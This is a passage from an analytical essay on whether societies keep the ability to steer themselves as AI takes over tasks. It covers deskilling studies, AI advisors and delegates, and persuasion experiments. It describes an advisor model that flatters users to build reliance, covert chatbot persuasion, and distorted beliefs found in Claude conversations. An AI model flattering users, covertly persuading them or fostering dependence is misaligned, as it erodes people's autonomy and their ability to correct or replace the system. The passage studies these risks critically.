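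Rule by the hundred clearly violates the principle. The principle also applies across borders, which matters for AI because a company in one country can change working life in another. Chin and colleagues cite the journalist Karen Hao's argument that AI companies have prospered by exploiting communities that do invisible work for them, such as the Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing material for OpenAI. Unlike American voters, those workers cannot change the laws under which OpenAI operates.

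Taken literally, however, the principle gives a say to almost everyone. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that people often cannot know whom a decision will affect until they make it. If a parliament is choosing between a railway and a dam that would flood a valley, the valley's residents are affected only if it chooses the dam. He therefore included everyone whom any of the options might affect, and concluded that nearly everyone should have a vote on nearly everything. Robert Nozick objected to the principle itself. If four men propose to a woman, her choice affects all of them deeply, but that does not entitle them to vote on whom she marries.

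A narrower rule gives a say only to people whom a government can force to obey. It handles Nozick's case, and under it, rule by the hundred is still wrong because they can force everyone to obey. But it gives the Kenyan workers no say over American law. The choice between the two rules depends on whether harm from abroad gives people a claim to a vote or only to better treatment. If some AI systems have interests, as Barnett thinks likely, the all-affected principle would give them a say too, and "human control" would then exclude some of those entitled to one.

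About 30 percent of the world's people are under 18, and almost none of them can vote. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving parents extra votes to cast for their children, and the political theorist David Runciman has argued for lowering the voting age to six. Children's exclusion is less serious than the one in the test case, because most children will be voters within two decades, while people subject to the hundred would never gain a say.

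Future people cannot steer society. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner to represent them, but they can neither choose nor dismiss the commissioner. People alive today can still leave them a society they will be able to change. For a control theorist, this is the most important thing people owe their descendants, whereas an outcome theorist would ask only how well those descendants will live.

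### When the majority steers

Minorities' claims are harder to satisfy, because a majority can steer a society well by its own standards while dominating everyone else. From 1921 to 1972 one unionist party governed Northern Ireland without interruption, and the mostly Catholic minority, about a third of the population, could vote but had no prospect of winning. Voters who win on some questions and lose on others share in steering, but it is hard to say that of people who always lose because of the group they belong to.

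A majority can also harm a minority without intending to. Chin and colleagues recount that between 2013 and 2019, Dutch authorities used algorithms to flag suspicious claims for childcare benefits. The algorithms discriminated against certain groups, and officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Dutch voters could have changed the policy throughout, but most had no reason to notice it. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, but this correction came years too late for many of the families.

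Giving each group a guaranteed share of power creates other problems. Since 1998, unionist and nationalist parties in Northern Ireland have had to govern together, and either side can bring the government down. Each has done so, leaving the region without a working government for about five of the seven years up to early 2024. The arrangement gave a permanent minority a real share of power but reduced the society's ability to act as a whole.

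Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over people. Calling a majority's rule domination therefore requires judging whether its power is legitimate, which counting votes cannot settle.

### Which readings are free of values

The control-based definition seemed attractive because people could apply it without agreeing on what is good. Counting any human ruler as human control best preserves this advantage, since it requires no rule about how people should share power. It still assumes that it matters whether the ruler is human, which Barnett would dispute. It also removes the main reason for people with opposed goals to accept the definition, which is that each side keeps a chance of prevailing later. When the hundred rule, nobody else has that chance, so a socialist and a libertarian living under them have no reason to care that their rulers are human.

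Most people would object to rule by a hundred people even if the hundred steered brilliantly, so their objection is not purely technical. There is a good technical argument against so few human rulers, which is that a hundred people notice less than eight billion do and have less variety to draw on when something goes wrong. But this argument weakens when AI systems can ask everyone how they are and invent responses.

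The other readings all depend on a rule for sharing power. If a majority must be able to change course, someone has to justify why half is the threshold and who belongs to the whole. If every state must have a share, someone has to justify giving Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India. If every person must have a share, its size matters. Requiring equal shares is a substantial moral claim, and formulas also exist for weighting power unequally. If a share of any size is enough, giving each person one ineffective vote would legitimise the hundred.

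One can avoid all of this by only describing who has control. "The hundred can change the country's course, and nobody else can" is a factual claim that people with very different values could check. To conclude from it that society is misaligned, one must also say whose control matters. The phrase "joint ability" in the definition of steering capacity implies an answer, which is why the hundred rulers seem not to meet that definition.

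Forethought offers an argument for sharing power broadly that even powerful people might accept. If leaders had to choose rules without knowing what position they would hold, they would have good reason to guard against AI-enabled coups, because with a hundred rulers among eight billion people, each person's chance of being a ruler would be one in 80 million. But actual rulers know their position, so the argument would persuade only those who already care about fairness.

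The control-based definition therefore needs a value premise to condemn rule by a few, but the premise can be modest. One such premise is that nobody should live permanently under decisions they have no effective way to help change. This does not require equal power or agreement about welfare, and a socialist and a libertarian could both accept it, though someone who believes in permanent rule by the wise could not.

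The premise also bears on the society that votes, after a fair debate, to permanently hand its major decisions to a hundred people or to AI systems. Adults who vote for the handover give up their own power, along with the power of those who voted against it, of the 30 percent who were too young to vote, and of everyone born afterwards.

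## Whether power to steer that is never used still counts

Suppose a country lets an AI system run its benefits agency, and the law allows any newly elected government to dismiss the system. No government has done so after forty years and ten elections. Voters may be content and able to replace the system next year if they changed their minds. Or they might fail if they tried, because nobody else knows how to assess a claim and payments would stop.

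Contented voters have latent control, meaning they could change course but haven't, and control is exercised when they do. Powerless voters have neither kind, only a law that seems to give them control, and from outside the two countries look alike. Suppose voters who had the power would still have a 5 percent chance of dismissing the system at each election, perhaps because of a scandal. They would then go ten elections without dismissing it about 60 percent of the time, while powerless voters would never dismiss it. Someone who started out thinking the two cases equally likely should, after forty years of elections without a dismissal, raise the chance that voters are powerless only from 50 to 63 percent.

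### Power as an ability

Theorists of power mostly agree that people can have a power without using it. Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, treats power as an ability and uses the term "exercise fallacy" for equating having a power with using it. Steven Lukes focused on the exercise of power in his 1974 book, but in the 2005 edition he accepted that power is a capacity its holder may never need to use.

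Morriss also warns against mistaking power for the resources that produce it, an error he calls the vehicle fallacy. The benefits law is one such resource. The political scientist Keith Dowding thinks resources can be a fair measure of power if we compare them with what other people have. For example, a party that wants to replace the AI system may have a large campaign budget, but we can infer little about its power from that until we know what the system's supplier can spend.

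Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness fits the benefits agency better. Ability is what someone could do in suitable conditions, while ableness is what she can do in her actual conditions. A trained claims assessor who cannot open the files has the ability to assess claims but not the ableness. Steering capacity has to mean ableness, because a society cannot steer if it could change course only under conditions it cannot bring about.

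People may lack an ability even if they would succeed if they tried. For example, someone with a severe fear of snakes might easily pick one up if she tried, but be unable to make herself try. Voters can be in a similar position if each would support replacing the system only after seeing that most others did.

Lukes also raises the possibility that the most effective power keeps people from having grievances at all. If the system that pays benefits also supplied most of the news about benefits, it could keep voters content without serving them well. Their contentment would then be poor evidence that they were in control.

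The voters could have lost their power without anyone taking it. In the dialogue *Nobody to shoot*, Hayward and Lukes (2012) disagree about how to describe people who are plainly constrained although no identifiable person seems responsible. Hayward would still speak of power and domination, but Lukes reserves these words for what agents do. Lukes starts from Morriss's question of why we need concepts of power at all. Someone looking for a person to blame has reason to side with him. The control-based definition does not depend on which of them is right, because it concerns what people can do and not who stopped them.

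### Control held in reserve

The philosopher Philip Pettit makes unused power central to his account of freedom, which he takes from the republican tradition that began in ancient Rome. On this account, a slave with a kind master is not free, because he can do as he likes only while the master allows it. Pettit (2019) applies this to governments in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, arguing that even expert and virtuous rulers dominate their subjects if only their own goodwill restrains them.

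Pettit considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens might wish. He doubts that any robot could keep the law up to date as people's sense of their own interests changed, though better AI has weakened this objection. His other objection, which does not depend on technology, is that unless citizens can decide whether to keep the robot, later generations will live under the will of the people who installed it.

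If unused power can make a ruler a master, it can also put citizens in control. Pettit imagines someone who travels too much on impulse and gives a friend her passport, telling him to return it only at a week's notice. When he refuses to hand it over one Friday, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he acts on her terms. Pettit thinks a state can be in this position if its citizens share equally in setting the terms on which it acts. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since nobody chose to set up the state and citizens never all agree on its terms, so he adds a test. If a planning decision lowers the value of your house, you should be able to regard it as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will.

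Elsewhere Pettit gives the example of a cowboy who lets his cattle wander as long as they are heading the right way. He controls them because he would turn them if they strayed. A cowboy asleep in the saddle would not, though he looks much the same from a distance.

Counting unused power has an awkward consequence, which Lovett and Pettit address in *Preserving Republican Freedom* when they reply to the philosopher Thomas Simpson. Simpson argues that if the people can control the state, they must also dominate every individual, since together they could turn the state against anyone. If we answer that millions of unorganised people cannot yet do anything together, we must also accept that unorganised voters could not dismiss the benefits system. We have to judge what a scattered majority can do by the same standard in both cases.

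A reserve power can influence people every day without anyone using it, because they anticipate how its holder would react. In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Suppose the company that supplies the benefits system could save 5 million by neglecting complaints but would lose a contract worth 100 million if the government replaced it. The company will deal with complaints as long as it thinks the chance of being replaced for neglecting them is above 5 percent.

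Whether a government's unused power to replace a company restrains that company depends on what the company believes. The company may go on behaving well after the government has lost this power, and if it finds out before the government does, it has no reason to say so. A power can also lapse in practice while it remains in law. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and a king who refused now would probably cause a crisis and lose.

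### Skills that people stop using

Abilities usually fade when people stop using them, so unused power to steer society may weaken over time. Experiments with AI assistants give some idea of how quickly people come to do worse alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant for twelve fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. These participants solved 57 percent of the last three problems and skipped 20 percent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

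The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants could pass this screening with the AI's answers. As a result, they excluded 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 who had the AI. In a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, they screened everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76 versus 89 percent.

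How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain the gap in scores.

The participants with an AI had less practice, and some apparently became less willing to make an effort, but they would not have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, whereas an official whose agency had just lost its AI system would have strong reasons to try. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but they tested people immediately after a single session and do not know whether the effect lasts or grows.

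Evidence from experienced professionals comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect these growths in late 2021. The centres continued to do some examinations without AI (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study.

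The study has serious weaknesses. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which could affect what the doctors found. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues describe the change as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of the job less and attend more to others. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis.

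A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after, while inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse at the end than at the start. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

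Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. This would be good news for latent control, since a society that dismissed an AI system might do badly at first and then recover.

### From people to institutions

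The doctors could recover because they had learned the job without AI. An institution eventually loses such people as staff leave, even if none of them forgets anything. If an agency has 1,000 people who can assess benefit claims by hand when an AI system takes over, 5 percent of those remaining leave each year, and the agency trains no replacements, about 600 will be left after ten years and 215 after thirty. Experiments on individuals cannot detect this loss.

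Institutions can also keep skills in ways that individuals cannot, such as writing procedures down, paying a few people to stay in practice, or hiring from abroad. Britain lost many experienced submarine designers and builders between designing its Vanguard and Astute classes. The Astute programme then ran years late, and Britain recovered its ability partly because the builder brought in help from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept designing submarines.

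The experiments also measure the wrong skill for most citizens, who have never assessed a benefit claim and don't need to. Voters need to be able to notice that payments are going wrong, agree on an alternative and get a government to adopt it. Tests of solving fractions and detecting polyps reveal little about these abilities. The willingness to persist with a difficult problem comes closest, but Liu's results on it are the least consistent. The studies therefore support a limited worry about the staff who would have to run a replacement, but provide very little evidence about whether the public would lose the ability to demand one.

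### Testing a power without using it

A government can test much of its reserve power without dismissing anything. Chin and colleagues' four requirements for control work as a checklist, applied here to the benefits agency.

| Requirement | Test | Sign that control has lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Setting new goals | Parliament changes a rule against the supplier's wishes | Rules change only when the supplier proposes it |
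| A working control loop | Auditors plant errors and time how long officials take to find and correct them | Only the system's own reports reveal errors |
| Enough capacity | Staff run one region without the system for a month | Claims pile up and never clear |
| Parts that work toward the same goals | The ministry orders the supplier to help a rival take over | The supplier delays or withholds records |

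Some of these tests already exist elsewhere. Airport scanners insert images of fake weapons into pictures of real luggage to check that staff are looking. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and audit performance with and without AI separately. A combined figure could rise for years while unassisted performance fell.

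One successful drill is weak evidence that a fallback works, because a fallback that fails half the time will still pass half its drills. Ten successes in a row make it unlikely that the fallback fails more than about a quarter of the time. Yearly drills would take ten years to provide that much evidence, but each one also keeps the staff in practice. If the agency chooses a quiet month and the supplier's engineers stand by, the drill shows only that people can manage under favourable conditions.

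If people do the job worse than the AI, drills also harm the claimants who get the wrong payment. Simulations avoid this but cannot show whether the fallback works with real claimants and real backlogs. Rolling one region back to the earlier arrangement for a few months gives better evidence but costs more.

If staff and the AI system disagree about a thousand claims in the drill, and only the system can determine who was right, the drill can't show whether staff decide claims correctly. The agency needs people who can judge a sample of the claims without knowing whether each answer came from staff or the system, and claimants need a way to appeal to them.

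None of this tests whether voters could dismiss the system against determined opposition. A supplier may cooperate with every drill because it knows that nobody intends to replace it. Better evidence comes from smaller conflicts, such as a court that overturned the system's decisions and enforced its ruling, or a government that cut the supplier's contract despite lobbying. If the supplier has won every dispute for forty years, its opponents may have had weak cases, but there is then no such evidence that voters could dismiss it.

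## Whether steering through AI advisors and delegates is human control

Voters who cannot judge a benefits system might still control it if they had AI systems of their own. An advisor could tell them that the system's supplier was neglecting complaints, and a delegate could oppose the supplier's lawyers. This is probably the most hopeful answer to gradual disempowerment. Greenblatt relies on such advice to keep people in power. Even Kulveit and colleagues, who doubt that it would be enough, list AI delegates among their remedies, because a faithful delegate could keep up in competition where people are too slow.

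Speed is the main reason to want a delegate as well as an advisor. If a rival's AI systems can run the equivalent of a board meeting in seconds, a board that spends a week considering its AI advisor's recommendations will fall behind. A delegate avoids this delay by acting without waiting for a person to decide, so the kind of help that works best against competition also leaves people with the least to do.

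### How advice turns into reliance

Advice seems safe because people can always ignore it. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman of McGill University argues that this freedom can shrink with use. In each round of his model, a person does what the advisor recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance, ε, grows with use and fades with disuse:

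next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the advisor's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly that reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε is the share of her behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so growth slows as that share shrinks. Oberman's example is a driver who asks for directions, finds they are usually right and stops checking them. A year later she cannot work out the route alone, although she still wants to go to the same places.

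The table gives the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice when η is 0.1 and she starts with no reliance.

| Rounds | No decay | Decay of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 50 | 99% | 67% |

Without decay, reliance keeps rising towards 100 percent, but with decay it settles at two thirds (0.1 divided by 0.15). These values only illustrate the equation, which Oberman calls a caricature.

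For any goal, he defines a person's power as the best result that any plan of hers can guarantee, whatever the advisor says. He takes this idea from Pettit's account of freedom. In the simplest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Alone, she would always choose the hard task. If her reliance is 65 percent and the advisor always recommends the easy task, she gets 0.35 per round on average. Her guarantee is therefore 0.35, even if the advisor has never recommended the easy task.

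Oberman's disempowerment index compares what she could have attained without the advisor with what she can expect now, judged by what she wanted at the start. It has three parts:

disempowerment = value already steered away + guarantee lost − credit for a helpful advisor

If she sold her house on the advisor's recommendation, for example, that value has already been steered away, because she cannot get the house back by ceasing to listen. Nothing like that happens in the task example, so the value already steered away is 0. At 65 percent reliance she has lost 0.65 of her guarantee. But if the advisor in fact always recommends the hard task, the credit is also 0.65, so the index is 0.

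An outcome theorist would accept the 0, since the person gets everything she wanted. A control theorist would point to the lost guarantee, because she now depends on the advisor to keep recommending the right task. The model can therefore represent both definitions of misalignment, but it does not help choose between them.

### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

An advisor may also have an incentive to make users rely on it. Oberman assumes that it is rewarded for the user's approval of each answer, and that users who rely on it more approve more. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user rely on it more, perhaps by flattering them.

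In his numerical example, the flattering answer lowers approval by 0.1 in that round. If the advisor gives it in the first round, it also raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round, and each round counts 5 percent less than the one before. The added approval totals 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and 0.102 in a session of 16 rounds. The advisor's best strategy is therefore to build reliance in a 16-round session but not in a 15-round one. In a relationship with no end, it would build reliance for 64 rounds, until about 47 percent of the person's behaviour followed its advice, and then give only helpful answers.

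A developer who tested this advisor in short sessions would find nothing wrong with it. Oberman proves that a check at launch cannot limit the eventual loss, because the conversations themselves change the quantity that the check measured. A cap on reliance, imposed from outside, limits how much of her guarantee a person can lose. Resetting the relationship after short enough sessions removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure recovers value that the advisor has already steered away, and both sacrifice some useful help. Resets also seem weaker in practice than in the model, because users remember past sessions, and someone who trusts the advisor will start the next one already relying on it. Oberman concedes that caps might fail for a whole society, because the people who enforce them would be using advisors too.

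The model leaves out some things that would make the loss larger. It covers one person with one advisor rather than millions sharing the same one, ignores the loss of skill through disuse, and assumes that what the person wants never changes. It also leaves out something that would make the loss smaller, which is that people can use advice to form their own plans. A driver might infer from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead, and then choose a third road. People use good advisors this way, and a society that did so would steer better than before.

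### Evidence from experiments and real conversations

People sometimes act on an AI's advice without thinking differently about the subject. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. Some participants received figures on past inflation, some talked with an AI for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending and saving, some did both, and some did neither. The AI generally recommended spending less. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same.

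This need not be a loss of control, though it looks like reliance in Oberman's sense. Most participants asked about their own household budgets, and Gorodnichenko and Heil suggest that people may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it. Someone who learns how to protect her savings has more control over whether she achieves a goal she already had.

Persuasion goes further, because it changes what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than a group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more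 than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat about something unrelated, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, they only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

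When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also volunteers whom the researchers paid to talk, whereas people at home can end the conversation whenever they like.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent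 of 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Measured in standard deviations, the open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert arguments.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence of AI persuasion at work in real politics, although campaigns and intelligence agencies can use it. This is good news, though eight weeks is a short time. Part of the explanation may also be that the covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

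Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or take over personal decisions. Claude might take over decisions by writing every message the user sent to a partner, for instance. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if people had 100 million conversations a day. They found moderate or severe potential for at least one of these effects in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

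Signs of actual harm were rarer. Sharma and colleagues found that users adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and acted in ways that did not fit their values in 0.018 percent. Some sent messages the AI had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures probably understate the harm, because it was counted only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. They also come from one company's product, and the classifiers sometimes made mistakes.

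Users' ratings partly support Oberman's assumption about approval. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential, but they rated conversations well below average when they had acted on the AI's words and regretted it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict the answers people will like. The model did not much favour or discourage disempowering answers, so the incentive to build reliance may be weaker in training than raw ratings suggest.

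### Deferring to an AI and coming to want something else

The experiments on advice and on persuasion point to two different losses. A tenant who favours rent control might stop following housing policy and vote however her AI assistant recommends. She would still want what she wanted before, but she would no longer decide for herself how to vote. Alternatively, months of conversation with the assistant might convince her that rent control is a mistake. She would still decide for herself, but what she wants would have changed.

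One way to tell these cases apart is to ask how each tenant would vote if someone switched the assistant off. The tenant who defers to it would go back to supporting rent control, perhaps after a confused first vote, while the tenant who has changed her mind would keep voting against it.

People who defer to an AI can still judge its choices against what they want, and complain. If the tenant looked at how she had been voting, she might be angry and change assistants. A change in what people want is harder to correct, because they no longer see anything wrong. An outcome theorist who judges a society by whether people get what they want now can even count that change as an improvement.

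But people change one another's minds constantly, and a society in which nobody could do so would be unable to choose a new direction. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Hackenburg's participants could inspect the reasons they were given but still could not pick out the false ones, so the chance to inspect reasons protects people only if they have the time and means to check them.

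A stricter test is whether the tenant would stand by her new opinion after learning how she came to hold it, including who chose the assistant's arguments and what it left out. This test is also imperfect because she would be judging with the opinions she has now. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, most users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them. Comparing her with similar tenants who use a different assistant would help, if a different assistant exists.

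*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that a single assistant that people regard as neutral can have considerable influence as its small choices of emphasis add up. The eight-week experiment suggests that they add up slowly for any one person. But a 1-point shift in the same direction across an electorate would turn a 50.5 to 49.5 percent win into a defeat by the same margin, and hardly any voter would notice the influence. The experiment also tested a chatbot that contradicted people, whereas *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50 percent more than other people did, and users trusted them more. Such assistants might mostly reinforce people's existing opinions, which would make it harder for a society to change course.

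### Conditions for a voter's AI delegate

A delegate acts without waiting for approval, so it needs stricter conditions than an advisor. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes that AI agents that know their users' preferences could represent them in public deliberations, from local to national. This could narrow the gap between what people want and what becomes law, since lawmakers learn what voters want mainly through occasional elections. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews research in which adding artificial delegates to votes gave results in line with full turnout. That is encouraging for people who seldom vote, if the delegates represent them accurately.

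A person who acts through a delegate could reasonably count as in control if the delegate is faithful to her, she can revoke it, she can understand what it does, and other people's delegates do not all come from the same supplier. Suppose the tenant's city asks its residents 1,000 questions a year, on topics from bus routes to rent control, and she sends a delegate to discuss them and vote.

A faithful AI delegate votes as the person it represents would if she had time to study the question. She can test this by answering 20 randomly chosen questions herself before she sees how it voted. If they agree on all 20, the delegate is unlikely to depart from her views on more than about one question in seven. At about 1,000 votes a year, that still allows some 140 wrong votes, so she would want to test it on more than 20 questions or on the ones she cares about most. The test also becomes unreliable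 if the delegate is her advisor, since they may agree only because her opinions have moved towards its own. Using separate systems to advise her and to vote for her would reduce this problem.

A delegate that understands the tenant perfectly can still vote wrongly if someone else shapes its information. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that political campaigns are learning to influence what chatbots tell voters. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to seek office, told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over this. The tenant's 20 questions would not reveal the problem if she had looked up the answers with the same chatbot.

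Ordinary delegation can be revoked, unlike the permanent loss of influence that worries Sienicki and Sienicki. The tenant could dismiss her delegate any day, but she could hardly answer 1,000 questions a year herself, and she could not take part if the other delegates settled most questions among themselves in seconds. In practice, she can only replace her delegate with another, so she needs alternatives and a record of her views that she can take with her. The city also needs a way to go on without any delegates, perhaps by asking its residents 20 questions a year instead of 1,000.

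The tenant needs to understand what her delegate does so that she knows when to revoke its authority. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that people may not know exactly what AI agents did or why, and that without this information the public cannot tell whether it would assent to decisions made on its behalf. A list of the delegate's votes is easy to provide, but its bargains are harder to follow, for example if it gave up a playground to win support for rent control. The delegate could explain itself, but people are poor at spotting false claims in a fluent explanation. The tenant would do better with a record that a tenants' union, a journalist or a rival company's AI could check. Citizens do not fully understand their human representatives either, so it seems too strict to require that she follow every step. It is enough if someone she has reason to trust can find out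 when the delegate has stopped serving her.

Delegates that are each at least 95 percent accurate can still produce the wrong result if they share a fault. Suppose 52 percent of residents support rent control. If every delegate has a 5 percent chance of recording its owner's view wrongly, and the mistakes are random, they nearly cancel out and 51.8 percent of the votes are in favour. If all the delegates come from one supplier and a shared fault makes them record 5 percent of supporters wrongly but no opponents, only 49.4 percent of the votes are in favour and the proposal fails.

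The risk is greater if the supplier has a preference of its own. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* warns that a few companies and models may in effect make decisions that millions of different people used to make. Hackenburg and colleagues add that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain power even if everyone had equal access to it, because suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. Having several suppliers would help, as long as their systems did not all have the same bias. The tenant cannot ensure this by choosing carefully, because it depends on what everyone else uses, so competition law or the city's own rules would have to ensure it.

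Even if all four conditions held, the residents could still lose control of the arrangement itself. Somebody decides which questions the city asks, how delegates may bargain, and whether a resident who turns up in person gets a hearing. *Agentic AI* (2026) compares this with the fight against spam. Institutions treated spam as a technical problem, which gave email users much cleaner inboxes but left them unable to influence the process or later changes to it. If delegates also voted on the rules for delegates, a fault in them could prevent its own correction. The residents would therefore have to settle those rules themselves, including whether to keep using delegates, at a pace people can manage.

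## What can be measured about lost steering

If a city's residents voted through AI delegates, a complete record of the votes would not be enough to tell whether the residents controlled the city. It would show what the delegates decided, but not what would have happened if the residents had wanted something different. The same difficulty applies to any claim that a society has lost or kept its ability to steer itself.

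### If people had wanted something else

The definition of steering capacity implies a basic test, which is whether the outcome would have changed if people had jointly wanted something else. Checking whether people get what they want now isn't enough. Suppose two countries each settle 100 policy questions, and in both the result matches what most citizens want on 70 of them. In one country, officials follow public opinion 70 percent of the time. In the other, an AI system ignores public opinion but happens to agree with it on 70 questions, so the outcomes would have been the same if citizens had wanted something else.

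Now suppose citizens in both countries change their minds on 20 typical questions. Before the change, the officials in one country and the AI system in the other each agreed with citizens on about 14 of the 20. The officials adjust, and still agree with them on about 14. The AI system changes nothing, so it now agrees with citizens only on the 6 or so questions where it used to disagree.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if people had wanted something else, but every study of causes has this problem. A doctor never sees how a patient who took a drug would have done without it, so she compares patients who took it with similar ones who did not. For a society, researchers can compare places or periods in which people wanted different things, or look for events that changed people's wishes but did not otherwise affect the result. Such events are rare, since a scandal that changes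 voters' minds usually changes officials' minds too. Drills like those for the benefits agency provide more direct evidence, but only about the powers they test.

The test also covers only part of steering capacity, because it takes what people want as given. If an AI system had shaped their wants, people might never want anything else, even though they would get it if they did.

Measuring control over each question separately may not show how much control society has overall. Chin and colleagues think humanity can gradually lose control as local decisions to delegate to AI accumulate, even if many of them are sensible. A country might be able to take back any one task from its AI systems but not a thousand tasks at once.

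### Counting attainable goals

"Something else" could mean a different speed limit or a ban on the largest AI systems. Counting all the results that people could bring about avoids having to pick a single alternative.

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of this kind, called empowerment, for any agent that acts on its surroundings. It is the channel capacity between the agent's actions and the states that follow, meaning the most information the agent could send through its actions to someone who saw only the results. A person with four buttons that reliably light four different lamps has 2 bits of empowerment (log₂ 4). If two buttons light the same lamp, she has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If every press lights a random lamp, she has none.

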